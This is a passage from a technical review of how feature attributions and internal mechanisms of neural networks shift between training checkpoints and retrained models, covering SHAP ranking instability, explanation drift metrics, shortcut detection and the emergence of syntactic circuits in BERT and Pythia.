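The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if training can return models that order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways. Checkpoints A and B from the sensor example are such models, since the first sensor has the larger attribution at A and the second has the larger attribution at B. A complete ranking must place one sensor above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both checkpoints, so a ranking that is both complete and stable will contradict the attributions at either A or B.

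Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple, and they verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The more important question is how often training produces such pairs of models. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats all features alike, swapping them gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking. Training is then equally likely to produce either ranking.

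This also requires the correlated features to be similarly important. Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs in data on 32,581 loans, including a borrower's age and length of credit history, with a correlation of 0.86. All three pairs kept their order in every model because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Training must also involve some randomness or a change in the data. Fifty runs of one program with different seeds produced identical rankings when random sampling of rows and columns was switched off.

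### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they measured the flip rate, the share of models that put the pair in the less common order. They classed a dataset as unstable if the flip rate exceeded 10% for any pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

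Their introduction presents the 68% as the proportion of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey would also have counted a swap between the ninth and tenth features. Larger datasets also have more pairs, so one is more likely to cross the threshold. Caraker and colleagues call 68% conservative because 20 models can easily miss a pair with a true flip rate of 10%. But by their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, so among hundreds of pairs, some could cross it that way.

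In a simulation more relevant to the top feature, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models on 10,000 artificial loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, the main reason for denial would have depended on which model the lender used.

Most of this evidence and much of the theory concern tree models. For boosted trees where two features have a correlation of ρ, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the larger and smaller attributions. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3, but the ratios they measured, based on how often the trees split on each feature, were between 1.3 and 2.5. The formula greatly overestimates the imbalance here, but the impossibility theorem does not depend on it.

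### Evidence from neural networks

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 neural networks on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Of the 435 feature pairs, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10% in these networks, compared with 162 (37%) in XGBoost models. Two closely related measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, swapped places in 40% of the networks.

SHAP has to approximate its values for neural networks by sampling, and this sampling could cause some of the swaps. To check this, the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable, and this fell to 4% with larger samples. Worst perimeter and worst area never swapped. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining, although the result comes from a single dataset of 569 examples, far fewer than are used to train most medical imaging networks.

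Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to judge whether film reviews were positive. They ranked neighbouring words by how much attention the network gave them and found that 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. For example, "not" and "bad" swapped places 40% of the time. All five versions started from the same pretrained network, which probably kept them similar. They treat this result as only suggestive, because attention weights are not SHAP values and the formal proof does not directly apply to them.

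### Averaging over at least 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which does not require ranking every pair of features. Engineers train M models independently, calculate each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average the results across models. If the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance, they report a tie.

Averaging works because the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/M. Let Δ be the true average difference between two features' attributions and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. To keep the chance of reversing their order at or below 5%, one needs approximately

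M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models. In one test on artificial data, using 25 brought the flip rate below 1%. In another, it reduced the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Some feature pairs need many more models. Worst perimeter and worst area still swapped ranks 29.8% of the time in averages over 25 XGBoost models. Caraker and colleagues report no swaps with 50, but they trained only 50 models, so every average over 50 probably used the same models and could not have differed. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

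Training 25 versions takes little compute for small tables of data but a great deal for a large network. A more basic problem for safety is that the average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, while only one of its models will fly the aircraft or monitor the patient. Averaging checkpoints A and B gives each temperature sensor 0.5, which fairly describes the pair but hides how differently the two checkpoints respond to a failed sensor. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and advise engineers who are debugging a deployed model to report its own SHAP values as well, with a warning that they are unstable.

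### Retraining only the final layer

Engineers often adapt a large image network by keeping most of it fixed and training a new final layer, which turns the network's internal features into scores for each class. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that training this new layer often changes the explanations, even though the layer held less than 10% of the parameters.

They took networks pretrained by several methods and trained only the final layer, using one of two losses. Cross-entropy compares the classes with one another, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. To test the explanations, they arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the picture of that class.

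Switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised this share for LRP maps from 52% to 92% on a network pretrained with DINO, and from 50% to 80% on one pretrained with MoCov2. Both are methods for learning from unlabelled images. The loss used for the final layer affected the explanations more than the pretraining method did. But gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to be interpretable.

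The likely cause is an ambiguity in cross-entropy. It converts the class scores y into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ over k of exp(y_k)

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a network has internal features u and v, and its score for "sheep" is u and its score for "cow" is v. If we add 5v to both, the scores become u + 5v and 6v. The difference is still u − v, so the network gives the same probabilities and has the same loss. But the gradient of the sheep score with respect to (u, v) has changed from (1, 0) to (1, 5), so v now looks like the main evidence for a sheep.

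Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that were equivalent in this way. LRP maps put 65.7% of the positive attribution on the right picture with one layer and 11.9% with the other. Binary cross-entropy removes the ambiguity because adding a constant to every score changes the loss. An engineer using gradients can also avoid the ambiguity by explaining the difference between two class scores, which is the same for both layers.

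This instability can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated, and no test of the network's predictions could detect it. An explanation may therefore improve or worsen after retraining even though the network makes the same decision for every image.

### An approval that cites the top feature

Suppose a regulator approves a tumour classifier partly because its most important feature is worst perimeter, which doctors consider reasonable evidence of cancer. The engineers later retrain it on the same data, and worst area becomes the most important feature. The stated reason for the approval no longer describes the model in use, even if its accuracy is unchanged. The new version may be just as safe, because the two measurements carry nearly the same information, but it may respond differently if one of them is wrong.

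If worst perimeter remains the top-ranked feature, that does not justify extending the approval either. A feature can have the same SHAP value in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in it. The regulator would still need evidence about how the new version behaves.

Caraker and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose unstable rankings, because Article 13 covers known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. No regulator has reviewed this interpretation. They also recommend reporting the importance of a group of correlated features as a whole. An approval that cited "measurements of cell size" would be more likely to stay accurate after retraining than one that cited "worst perimeter". The approval could also specify how far the output may move when the perimeter measurement is wrong by 5%. Engineers can test this by running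 each new version.

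## Comparing explanations between training checkpoints

A regulator who approved a tumour classifier partly because of its most important feature would want to know when a different feature became the most important. One way to find out is to explain the same inputs at every checkpoint and measure how much the attributions change. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Sahil Dhayalkar calls this change explanation drift and proposes using it to decide which checkpoint to keep. The idea is that once the attributions stop changing, the evidence the model uses has stabilized.

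### How to calculate drift

At each epoch t, the method explains a fixed probe set P. It computes an attribution aⱼ for every token (a word or part of a word) and converts it to a share of the total for that input:

ãⱼ = |aⱼ| / ( Σ over k of |aₖ| + ε )

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The drift for one input is 1 minus the rank correlation ρ between its attributions at two consecutive epochs. The drift for the epoch is the average over the probe set:

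Dₜ = (1/|P|) Σ over x in P of [ 1 − ρ( ãₜ(x), ãₜ₋₁(x) ) ]

Suppose the words in "the film was dull" have shares of 5%, 15%, 20% and 60%, and at the next epoch "film" and "was" swap shares. The rank correlation between the two epochs is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. Two unrelated rankings would give a drift of about 1.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the tokens, so it misses changes in the size of their attributions. Suppose a marker that gives away the label has 31% of the attribution, and three ordinary words have 30%, 20% and 19%. At the next epoch, the marker has 90% and the words have 5%, 3% and 2%. The drift is zero because the order is the same. Dhayalkar mentions cosine similarity as an alternative, which would give a drift of 0.34 here. Neither measure can detect a word that switches from supporting an answer to opposing it, because the shares ignore signs.

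The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the mean drift over a short window, here two epochs, is no higher than the median for the whole run of T epochs:

RSP = min { t : (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median(D₂, …, D_T) }

Developers don't have to choose a threshold, because the run supplies its own.

### Epoch 3 in every run

Dhayalkar tested the method on DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small pretrained language models. The tasks were SST-2, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and QNLI, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each training run lasted five epochs, with three random seeds per setting. In each run, Dhayalkar used gradient times input to explain 500 probe examples.

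A second experiment repeated these runs with a shortcut. Dhayalkar added a special token that matched the label to the start of 80% of the training examples, and left the validation examples clean. The average validation accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Normal data, epoch 3 | Normal data, peak | Shortcut, epoch 3 | Shortcut, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 | 91.21 | 88.03 | 89.87 |
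| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 | 88.91 | 83.51 | 84.56 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 | 92.09 | 89.68 | 90.63 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 | 91.39 | 88.55 | 88.82 |

The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 24 runs. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that attributions stabilize early, while further training adds little accuracy.

But the result may be arithmetic. Five epochs give only four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If these fall steadily, their median is halfway between D₃ and D₄, which is also the mean drift for the window that starts at epoch 3. Epoch 3 therefore always meets the condition, and epoch 2 never does, because D₂ is larger than D₄. Three invented runs show the consequences:

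| Run | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Median | Mean from epoch 2 | Mean from epoch 3 | Stabilization point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift falls sharply | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Drift hardly falls | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.785 | 3 |
| Drift rises | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the second run, the order of the words still changes almost completely at every epoch, but the result is the same as in the first run. In the third run, the attributions change more at each epoch than at the previous one, but they count as stable under the rule at epoch 2.

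With four values, the rule always finds a stabilization point. Epochs 2 and 3 form one window and epochs 4 and 5 form another, so only one of these windows can contain the largest drift. The mean of the other is therefore at most the mean of the two middle values, which is the median.

Longer training would not solve the problem. When drift falls steadily, the rule always puts the stabilization point about halfway through the run, such as epoch 5 of 9 or epoch 11 of 21. Extending a run would therefore move the point later, even if the early epochs stayed the same.

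Dhayalkar also describes the rule in words, saying that drift must stay below the threshold for the whole window. Under that version, a steady fall in drift over five epochs would always put the stabilization point at epoch 4. The drift curves, which the paper reports as dropping early in training, are better evidence than the stabilization point that attributions settled. With a fixed threshold chosen before training, a run could at least fail to meet the rule.

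### A stable explanation of a shortcut

Even a true stabilization point would not show that the model was using good evidence. In the shortcut experiment, Dhayalkar measured the share of attribution that went to the special token in 200 training examples. In the plotted runs, this share peaked near the stabilization point. A developer who chose the epoch 3 checkpoint because its explanations looked settled would have picked a model that appeared, from its attributions, to rely heavily on the shortcut.

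The stabilization point was epoch 3 with and without the special token, so it did not reveal the shortcut. Accuracy on clean data was more informative. At epoch 3, DistilBERT scored 88.08% on QNLI after normal training and 83.51% after training with the shortcut. But a developer with only the contaminated data would have had no normal run for comparison and might have found 83.51% acceptable.

The token's attribution share exposed the shortcut, but someone had to know which token to measure, just as Zhou and colleagues had to know where the watermark was in their bird photographs. Finding the shortcut without knowing this is easier in text than in images, because anyone who listed the tokens with the highest attributions would probably notice a strange one that kept appearing at the start of the examples. A real shortcut, such as an ordinary word that happens to be common in positive reviews,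 would be harder to spot.

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* suggests that stopping training near the stabilization point can preserve or improve a model's robustness, but it reports no test of this on a different kind of data. It also notes that longer runs might have several stable phases and that other attribution methods could give different drift curves.

### Following a language model's mistakes

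A drift score shows how much attributions changed but not what they moved towards. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tracks the direction. Its researchers collected instructions that the language model Olmo-3-7B-Think failed to follow after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens.

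A word has a positive attribution if it pushed the model towards the mistake, and a negative one if it pushed the model towards the correct alternative. For example, if the user has forbidden commas and the model is about to write one, the word "commas" in the request should have a negative attribution. Explaining a difference in scores also avoids the ambiguity that Gairola and colleagues found in explanations of a single class score.

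The researchers followed the same failures through eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, one after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and three from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the attributions most, especially between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Most of this change was in the attributions for words in the task description and in the answer so far. Attributions for the instructions, such as the ban on commas, moved in the right direction more gradually. Training on pairs of answers moved the attributions for all three groups of words further in that direction, and reinforcement learning made a smaller difference.

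This does not mean that supervised fine-tuning generally changes attributions more than later training does. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* points out that the test measured instruction following, which supervised fine-tuning targets more directly than reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning also came first, which left fewer mistakes for the later stages to correct.

The researchers interpret the shifts as evidence that training corrected the failures in the intended way. But the largest shifts coincided with the largest drops in the model's preference for the wrong token. The attribution method divides this preference among the words, so their scores would tend to fall with it anyway. The researchers also chose cases that the model had failed at the start, which left plenty of room for improvement. They would have needed to follow cases it had got right to find out whether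 the same training introduced new faults. A separate test is more reassuring because hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop a model from making its mistake.

Tracking attributions is most convincing when experts know which inputs a good model should use. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a small convolutional network that sorts elliptic curves (equations important in number theory) into two classes. Its inputs are numbers associated with successive primes. After one epoch, the network's average gradients looked like noise. By epoch 7, they were concentrated on the small primes, where the average values for the two classes were already known to differ. Engineers would hope to see this kind of change, but few safety-critical tasks have such a clear expected answer.

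### When an explanation should change

Researchers disagree about whether change between checkpoints counts for or against an explanation method. *COSE* (2023) treats change as desirable, because a network's saliency maps should reflect what it learns between the first epoch and the last. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, reward stability instead. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

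ERI = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the distance between two explanations. One version compares successive checkpoints, or models trained from different random seeds, and gives a score of 1 if the explanation does not change.

The two aims are compatible if explanations change only when the model's behaviour does. Sengupta and colleagues ask for stability only when an update barely affects predictions. However, a model's response to a fault can change while its predictions on the available data stay the same, as with checkpoints A and B of the temperature model. Their gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.22. Observational SHAP gives identical attributions for both, so its reliability score is perfect even though it misses the difference that matters when a sensor fails.

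Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score for stability over time. In one test, a constant explanation scored 1.00 and gradient times input scored 0.21. When they built simple models from the features each explanation ranked highest, the model based on gradient times input accounted for 87% of the variation in the target, while the model based on the constant explanation accounted for none.

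They also propose using the index to choose between checkpoints that predict about equally well. They tested this on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, trained from ten random seeds to forecast electricity demand. They write that choosing by the index and choosing by validation loss gave the same checkpoint for seven seeds, but their table shows agreement for only six. For the other four, they report that the checkpoint chosen by the index had a loss within 1% to 2% of the lowest. The average index at the chosen checkpoints was 0.91.

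All the chosen checkpoints came from epochs 5 to 15. Yet the paper reports that the index varied widely between seeds from about epoch 10 to epoch 40 and became more consistent after epoch 50. The test also compared attributions averaged over many inputs, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. If the model relied on temperature for one forecast and on yesterday's demand for another, and then swapped them, the average would stay the same.

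A more serious problem is that the comparison of explanation methods uses the same number for two opposite measures. For Integrated Gradients on the electricity data, 0.93 is both the drift between checkpoints in a table, where lower is better, and the reliability score in an appendix, where higher is better. One of the drift values for SHAP on another dataset is negative, which is impossible for a distance, so the table probably contains similarities. Until this is resolved, the paper's figures can't show which method is most stable between checkpoints.

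### Telling a changed model from a noisy explanation

Some attributions fluctuate too much during training to follow. Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues tracked LRP and Grad-CAM on networks that classified small images of clothes or everyday objects in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*. They summarised each map by its overall size and its entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Attributions generally became larger and more concentrated during training, but the Grad-CAM values were too volatile to give significant results. Grad-CAM had passed the original randomisation test, which checks for sensitivity to the weights, but this sensitivity did not make it suitable for monitoring.

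The trend towards larger, more concentrated attributions appeared both in a network that fitted its data well and in one that was slightly overfitting, having begun to learn peculiarities of its training examples. The two networks used different datasets, which limits the comparison, but the result suggests that a developer can't take increasingly focused attributions as a sign that a network will work on new data. However, Terzieva and colleagues found that some correlations between attributions and performance differed when a model was overfitting, so the maps may contain a weaker signal of overfitting.

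Attribution methods that use random sampling also add their own noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by using two random seeds. One controlled model training, and the other controlled which 100 background examples SHAP used to fill in unknown features. By changing one seed at a time, they could compare the effect of retraining with that of rerunning SHAP on the same model.

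On a credit dataset with 45,000 records, two runs of SHAP on the same neural network disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. A better way of choosing the background examples reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs. On small datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on large ones it caused less. This fits Caraker and colleagues' result on a small set of tumour records.

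The choice of score also affects how much explanations appear to change. Hwang and colleagues found that the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded their threshold for notable disagreement, even when the top three features often changed. When several features have similar attributions, a tiny numerical change can reorder them. Using a fixed set of summarised background examples made repeated runs more consistent, but often moved the explanations further from those computed with the full training data. An engineer could therefore reduce the measured drift between checkpoints while making the explanations less accurate.

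Gradient times input involves no such sampling, so Dhayalkar's drift curves largely avoid this source of noise. But drift within a run may be low partly because all its checkpoints share the same starting weights. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features from molecular measurements of coral. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped hardly more than chance, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. When the starting weights were the same but the training samples differed, the index rose to between 0.13 and 0.30. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but the result shows why developers can't rely on low drift within one run to predict how explanations will change after retraining.

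Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, shows how to check a settling rule before relying on it. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B that responded most, and tracked these neurons, instead of attributions, through training. To measure noise, Wilam used two sets of prompts with the same design. At a single checkpoint, the groups of neurons identified with each set overlapped by 84%, so a difference of about 16% between checkpoints could be noise.

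An early version of the settling rule gave false results, as the rule for the stabilization point can. For 12 pieces of grammar, the neurons appeared to settle near the end of training, but only because the last checkpoints were closer together. On a short extra branch of training, all 169 groups appeared to settle at the first checkpoint. Wilam corrected the rule and tested it by adding artificial settling to the measurements. The corrected rule detected at least 99% of the abrupt cases and gave no false alarms in 338 trials without added settling.

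Under the corrected rule, none of the 169 groups of neurons counted as settled. For the 16 pieces of grammar where Wilam could also measure performance, the model had mostly stopped improving after the first 4% of training. The rule could have missed gradual settling late in the run, and the study covers only one model. Even so, the results show that the inside of a network can keep changing long after its performance on a task has levelled off, so an engineer who sees internal changes cannot assume that the model's behaviour has changed.

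### Using drift as an alarm

Engineers can use drift monitoring to decide where to look. To set the alarm level, they could explain the same checkpoint several times to measure the noise in the explanation method, and also compare explanations across several ordinary retrained models. The alarm should go off only when a change is larger than these differences. They should also compare each new version with the approved one as well as the previous one. Otherwise, a feature's share of the attribution could fall by 2 percentage points at each of 20 updates, losing 40 points in total, without setting off an alarm set at 5 points per update.

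An alarm does not show whether the change was good or bad. Attributions moved both when Olmo learned to follow instructions and when DistilBERT learned a shortcut. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine what the attributions moved towards and then test the model directly, for example by removing a suspicious token and checking whether the answer changes.

Explanations that stay stable between checkpoints are weak evidence that a model still performs well. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a fraud detector that is not a neural network and isolates unusual transactions through random splits of the data. Over four later periods, the share of attribution held by its top five features barely moved, from 18% to 17%, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, partly because fraud became rarer.

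Ozechi then retrained the detector and tested whether its old explanations still applied. Replacing the features that the old explanations ranked highest with typical values changed the new models' scores, but replacing the features named in fresh explanations consistently changed them more. An old explanation can therefore remain partly right after retraining, which makes it easy to keep using by mistake. Ozechi recommends treating each explanation as specific to the model that produced it, so engineers would need to generate new ones after every update, even if the drift score is low.

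## A language model that learned grammar abruptly

Explanation drift can show when a network changed, but not which changes it needed in order to learn. To find that out, researchers have to alter the training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They tracked one internal structure as it formed, then trained more networks while encouraging or discouraging that structure. They call this approach developmental analysis.

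### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT contains many attention heads, which set how much the network uses each word when it processes another. Once BERT is trained, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "birds build ugly nests", one head may link "ugly" to "nests", the noun it describes, while another links "nests" to the verb "build". Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

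To measure it, they treat each head as a guesser. For every word xᵢ, the head's guess at its grammatical partner is the word with the strongest attention link in either direction:

guess(xᵢ) = argmax over j of max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight between words i and j. If the strongest links between "ugly" and the other words are 0.1 for "birds", 0.2 for "build" and 0.6 for "nests", the guess is "nests", which is correct. For each type of relation, the researchers picked the head whose guesses were most often correct. The share of correct guesses over all relations is the unlabelled attachment score, which they computed on 1,000 newspaper documents with known grammar.

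A high score means some head tracks each relation, but it does not show that the network uses this information. In the beer-review experiment, the attention weights were a poor guide to what that network used.

The researchers therefore measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test made of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

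### Structure first, ability after

Chen and colleagues trained three networks from different random seeds on books and Wikipedia. In all three, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score jumped as this fall began and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and only then did the BLiMP score start to climb quickly. The researchers call the two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and locate each one where the curve f bends most sharply upwards:

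onset = argmax over t of { [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] }

Suppose a score is 20, 21, 45 and 50 at four consecutive checkpoints. It rises by 1, then 24, then 5, so the onset is at the second checkpoint. Like Dhayalkar's rule for the stabilization point, this rule always returns an answer, even for a curve that bends gently, so the evidence that the change was abrupt has to come from the curves.

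Chen and colleagues checked two ways the curves could mislead. Accuracy can jump when a smoothly rising quantity crosses a threshold, so they repeated the analysis with continuous scores. Training can also move the parameters further in some steps than others, so they replaced the step count with measures such as the distance from the starting weights. The jumps remained in both analyses. Five BERT networks from another research group showed a compatible pattern, although their checkpoints were too far apart to date the onsets precisely.

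### Promoting and suppressing the structure

The order of the two onsets does not prove that the ability depends on the structure. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ over i, Σ over xⱼ in D(xᵢ) of γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in missing words, and D(xᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on xᵢ. The score γ is the strongest attention that any head gives from one word to the other, plus the strongest in the opposite direction. When λ is positive, attention to grammatical neighbours raises the loss, so training suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it.

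The table gives averages over three seeds. The losses leave out the added term, and lower is better.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

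When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and grammatical ability stayed well below normal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The suppressed networks still did better than guessing, so they had some other source of grammatical information.

The penalty's design may be part of the reason, because γ counts only the strongest head. If one head gives a neighbour an attention weight of 0.6, that direction adds 0.6 to γ, but if six heads give it 0.1 each, the same total attention adds only 0.1. A network could therefore keep some of the information by spreading it over several heads.

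The suppressed networks also learned a competing strategy. Their loss began to drop at about 6,000 steps, long before grammatical structure normally appears, and for a while they did better than normal networks. They improved first at using long stretches of context, and their attention depended less on how close two words were. Chen and colleagues infer that these networks relied on the meaning of the wider text instead of local grammar. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the networks had learned this strategy, the usual jump in grammatical structure never occurred.

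Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps had the opposite effect, and the structure then formed sooner and more strongly than usual. At 100,000 steps, these networks had a slightly lower loss than normal ones but no significant advantage on BLiMP or on GLUE, a collection of language tasks for fine-tuned models. By 300,000 steps, the difference in loss had disappeared. The researchers had also chosen 3,000 steps from several durations because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which biases the comparison in favour of these networks. The result is better evidence that the two strategies compete than that a temporary penalty improves training.

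Lifting the penalty midway through the alternative transition made networks perform worse on every measure than lifting it before or after the transition. If this holds more widely, developers could damage a network by changing the training settings at the wrong moment, and they might not anticipate that moment. The suppressed networks improved abruptly several times, at different context lengths, while their overall loss fell smoothly.

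### What a finished network cannot show

Earlier evidence that these heads matter came from fully trained networks. Researchers had found heads that matched grammatical relations, and removing them did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues explain why neither finding is conclusive. A structure found by inspection may be a side effect of training with no function, as the human chin may be a side effect of evolution.

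Ablation (disabling a component and measuring the effect) gives stronger evidence but can still mislead. A component may be useful early in training and later become redundant, while other parts of the network adjust to cancel its output. If it is then removed, those parts still compensate for the missing output, which makes the component look essential.

Even a perfect ablation would show only what the network uses now. In the hand X-ray experiment, adding or removing the hospital tag showed whether a network relied on it, but not whether the network would have learned to read the bones better if the tag had been missing for the first few thousand steps. To find out what a shortcut kept a network from learning, researchers have to train the network again without the shortcut.

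Comparing finished networks would not have helped with BERT either. Across 25 published networks that differed only in their random seeds, the attachment score did not correlate significantly with the loss or with BLiMP. This fits the suppression results if every normal run develops enough of the structure and having more makes no difference. In the networks with the structure promoted, grammatical ability appeared before the attachment score had levelled off, so Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold.

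One weakness of the intervention is that the penalty can change more than its target. Grammatically related words are often next to each other in English, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

### A mechanism that moved after the ability was learned

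Later work on larger models shows how much a finished network can differ from the one that first acquired an ability. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, matches verbs to subjects. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model should continue with "are", which agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". The billion-parameter version was 99.0% accurate by step 2,000 of 143,000, but 94.8% accurate at the end of training.

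Early in training, two attention heads in the last layer carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers lower had become the most important. In every model Yao and colleagues examined, including ten smaller ones, the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

They confirmed the importance of components by intervening on them:

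necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

G is the logarithm of how many times more probable the correct verb is than the wrong one. In the final billion-parameter model, G was 3.48. When the researchers replaced the activations of 18 neurons and the new leading head with average values, G fell by 78% to 0.76, and this percentage is the circuit's necessity. An engineer who analysed only the final model would correctly identify the head that matters now, but could wrongly assume that the model had learned agreement through that head.

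Circuits do not always become tidier with training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of OLMo-2-1B, found that component reuse peaked early in training and then declined. It also recorded large gains in ability near the end, when the developers switched to curated data. Accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on a colour-copying task and from 27% to 60% on a set of easy science questions. Monitoring that stopped after the early transitions would have missed these gains.

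### Following features across checkpoints

Yao and colleagues started from a known ability and looked for the parts responsible. A crosscoder can help when researchers do not know which internal patterns to track. It describes a network's activations as combinations of a few "features", which here means recurring patterns inside the network and not parts of its input. One shared dictionary covers several checkpoints, so researchers can follow the same feature from one to the next:

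f = ReLU( Σ over c of E_c x_c + b )  x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c holds the activations at checkpoint c for a given piece of text, E_c and D_c are matrices learned for that checkpoint, and f is the shared list of feature strengths. Training makes each reconstruction x̂_c close to the real activations while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied this to three families of language models. For each feature, they estimated how much the preference for the correct verb would fall without it, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia, a feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion words or word fragments of training text, so it mattered almost only in the finished model.

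The early features often responded to fragments such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to broader classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had levelled off.

These histories depend heavily on the method. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with Integrated Gradients, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a causal relationship. People also had to interpret the features, which is partly subjective. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that an ℓ1 penalty, a common way to keep the feature list sparse, can make shared features look specific to one model. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, so some of their checkpoint-specific features may have existed at other checkpoints.

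The choice of checkpoints also matters. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar dictionary to the weights of Pythia's output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for words. With all the study's checkpoints included, 24% of the features peaked early and decayed, compared with 0.02% when the checkpoints before step 256 were left out.

The main result from He and colleagues makes it harder to date when a model acquires an ability. At training step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a simple classifier could tell from the activations, with almost perfect accuracy, whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The activations contained the information, but the output layer could not yet use it. In small models, the researchers closed this gap sooner by raising only the output layer's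 learning rate, and the final losses hardly changed.

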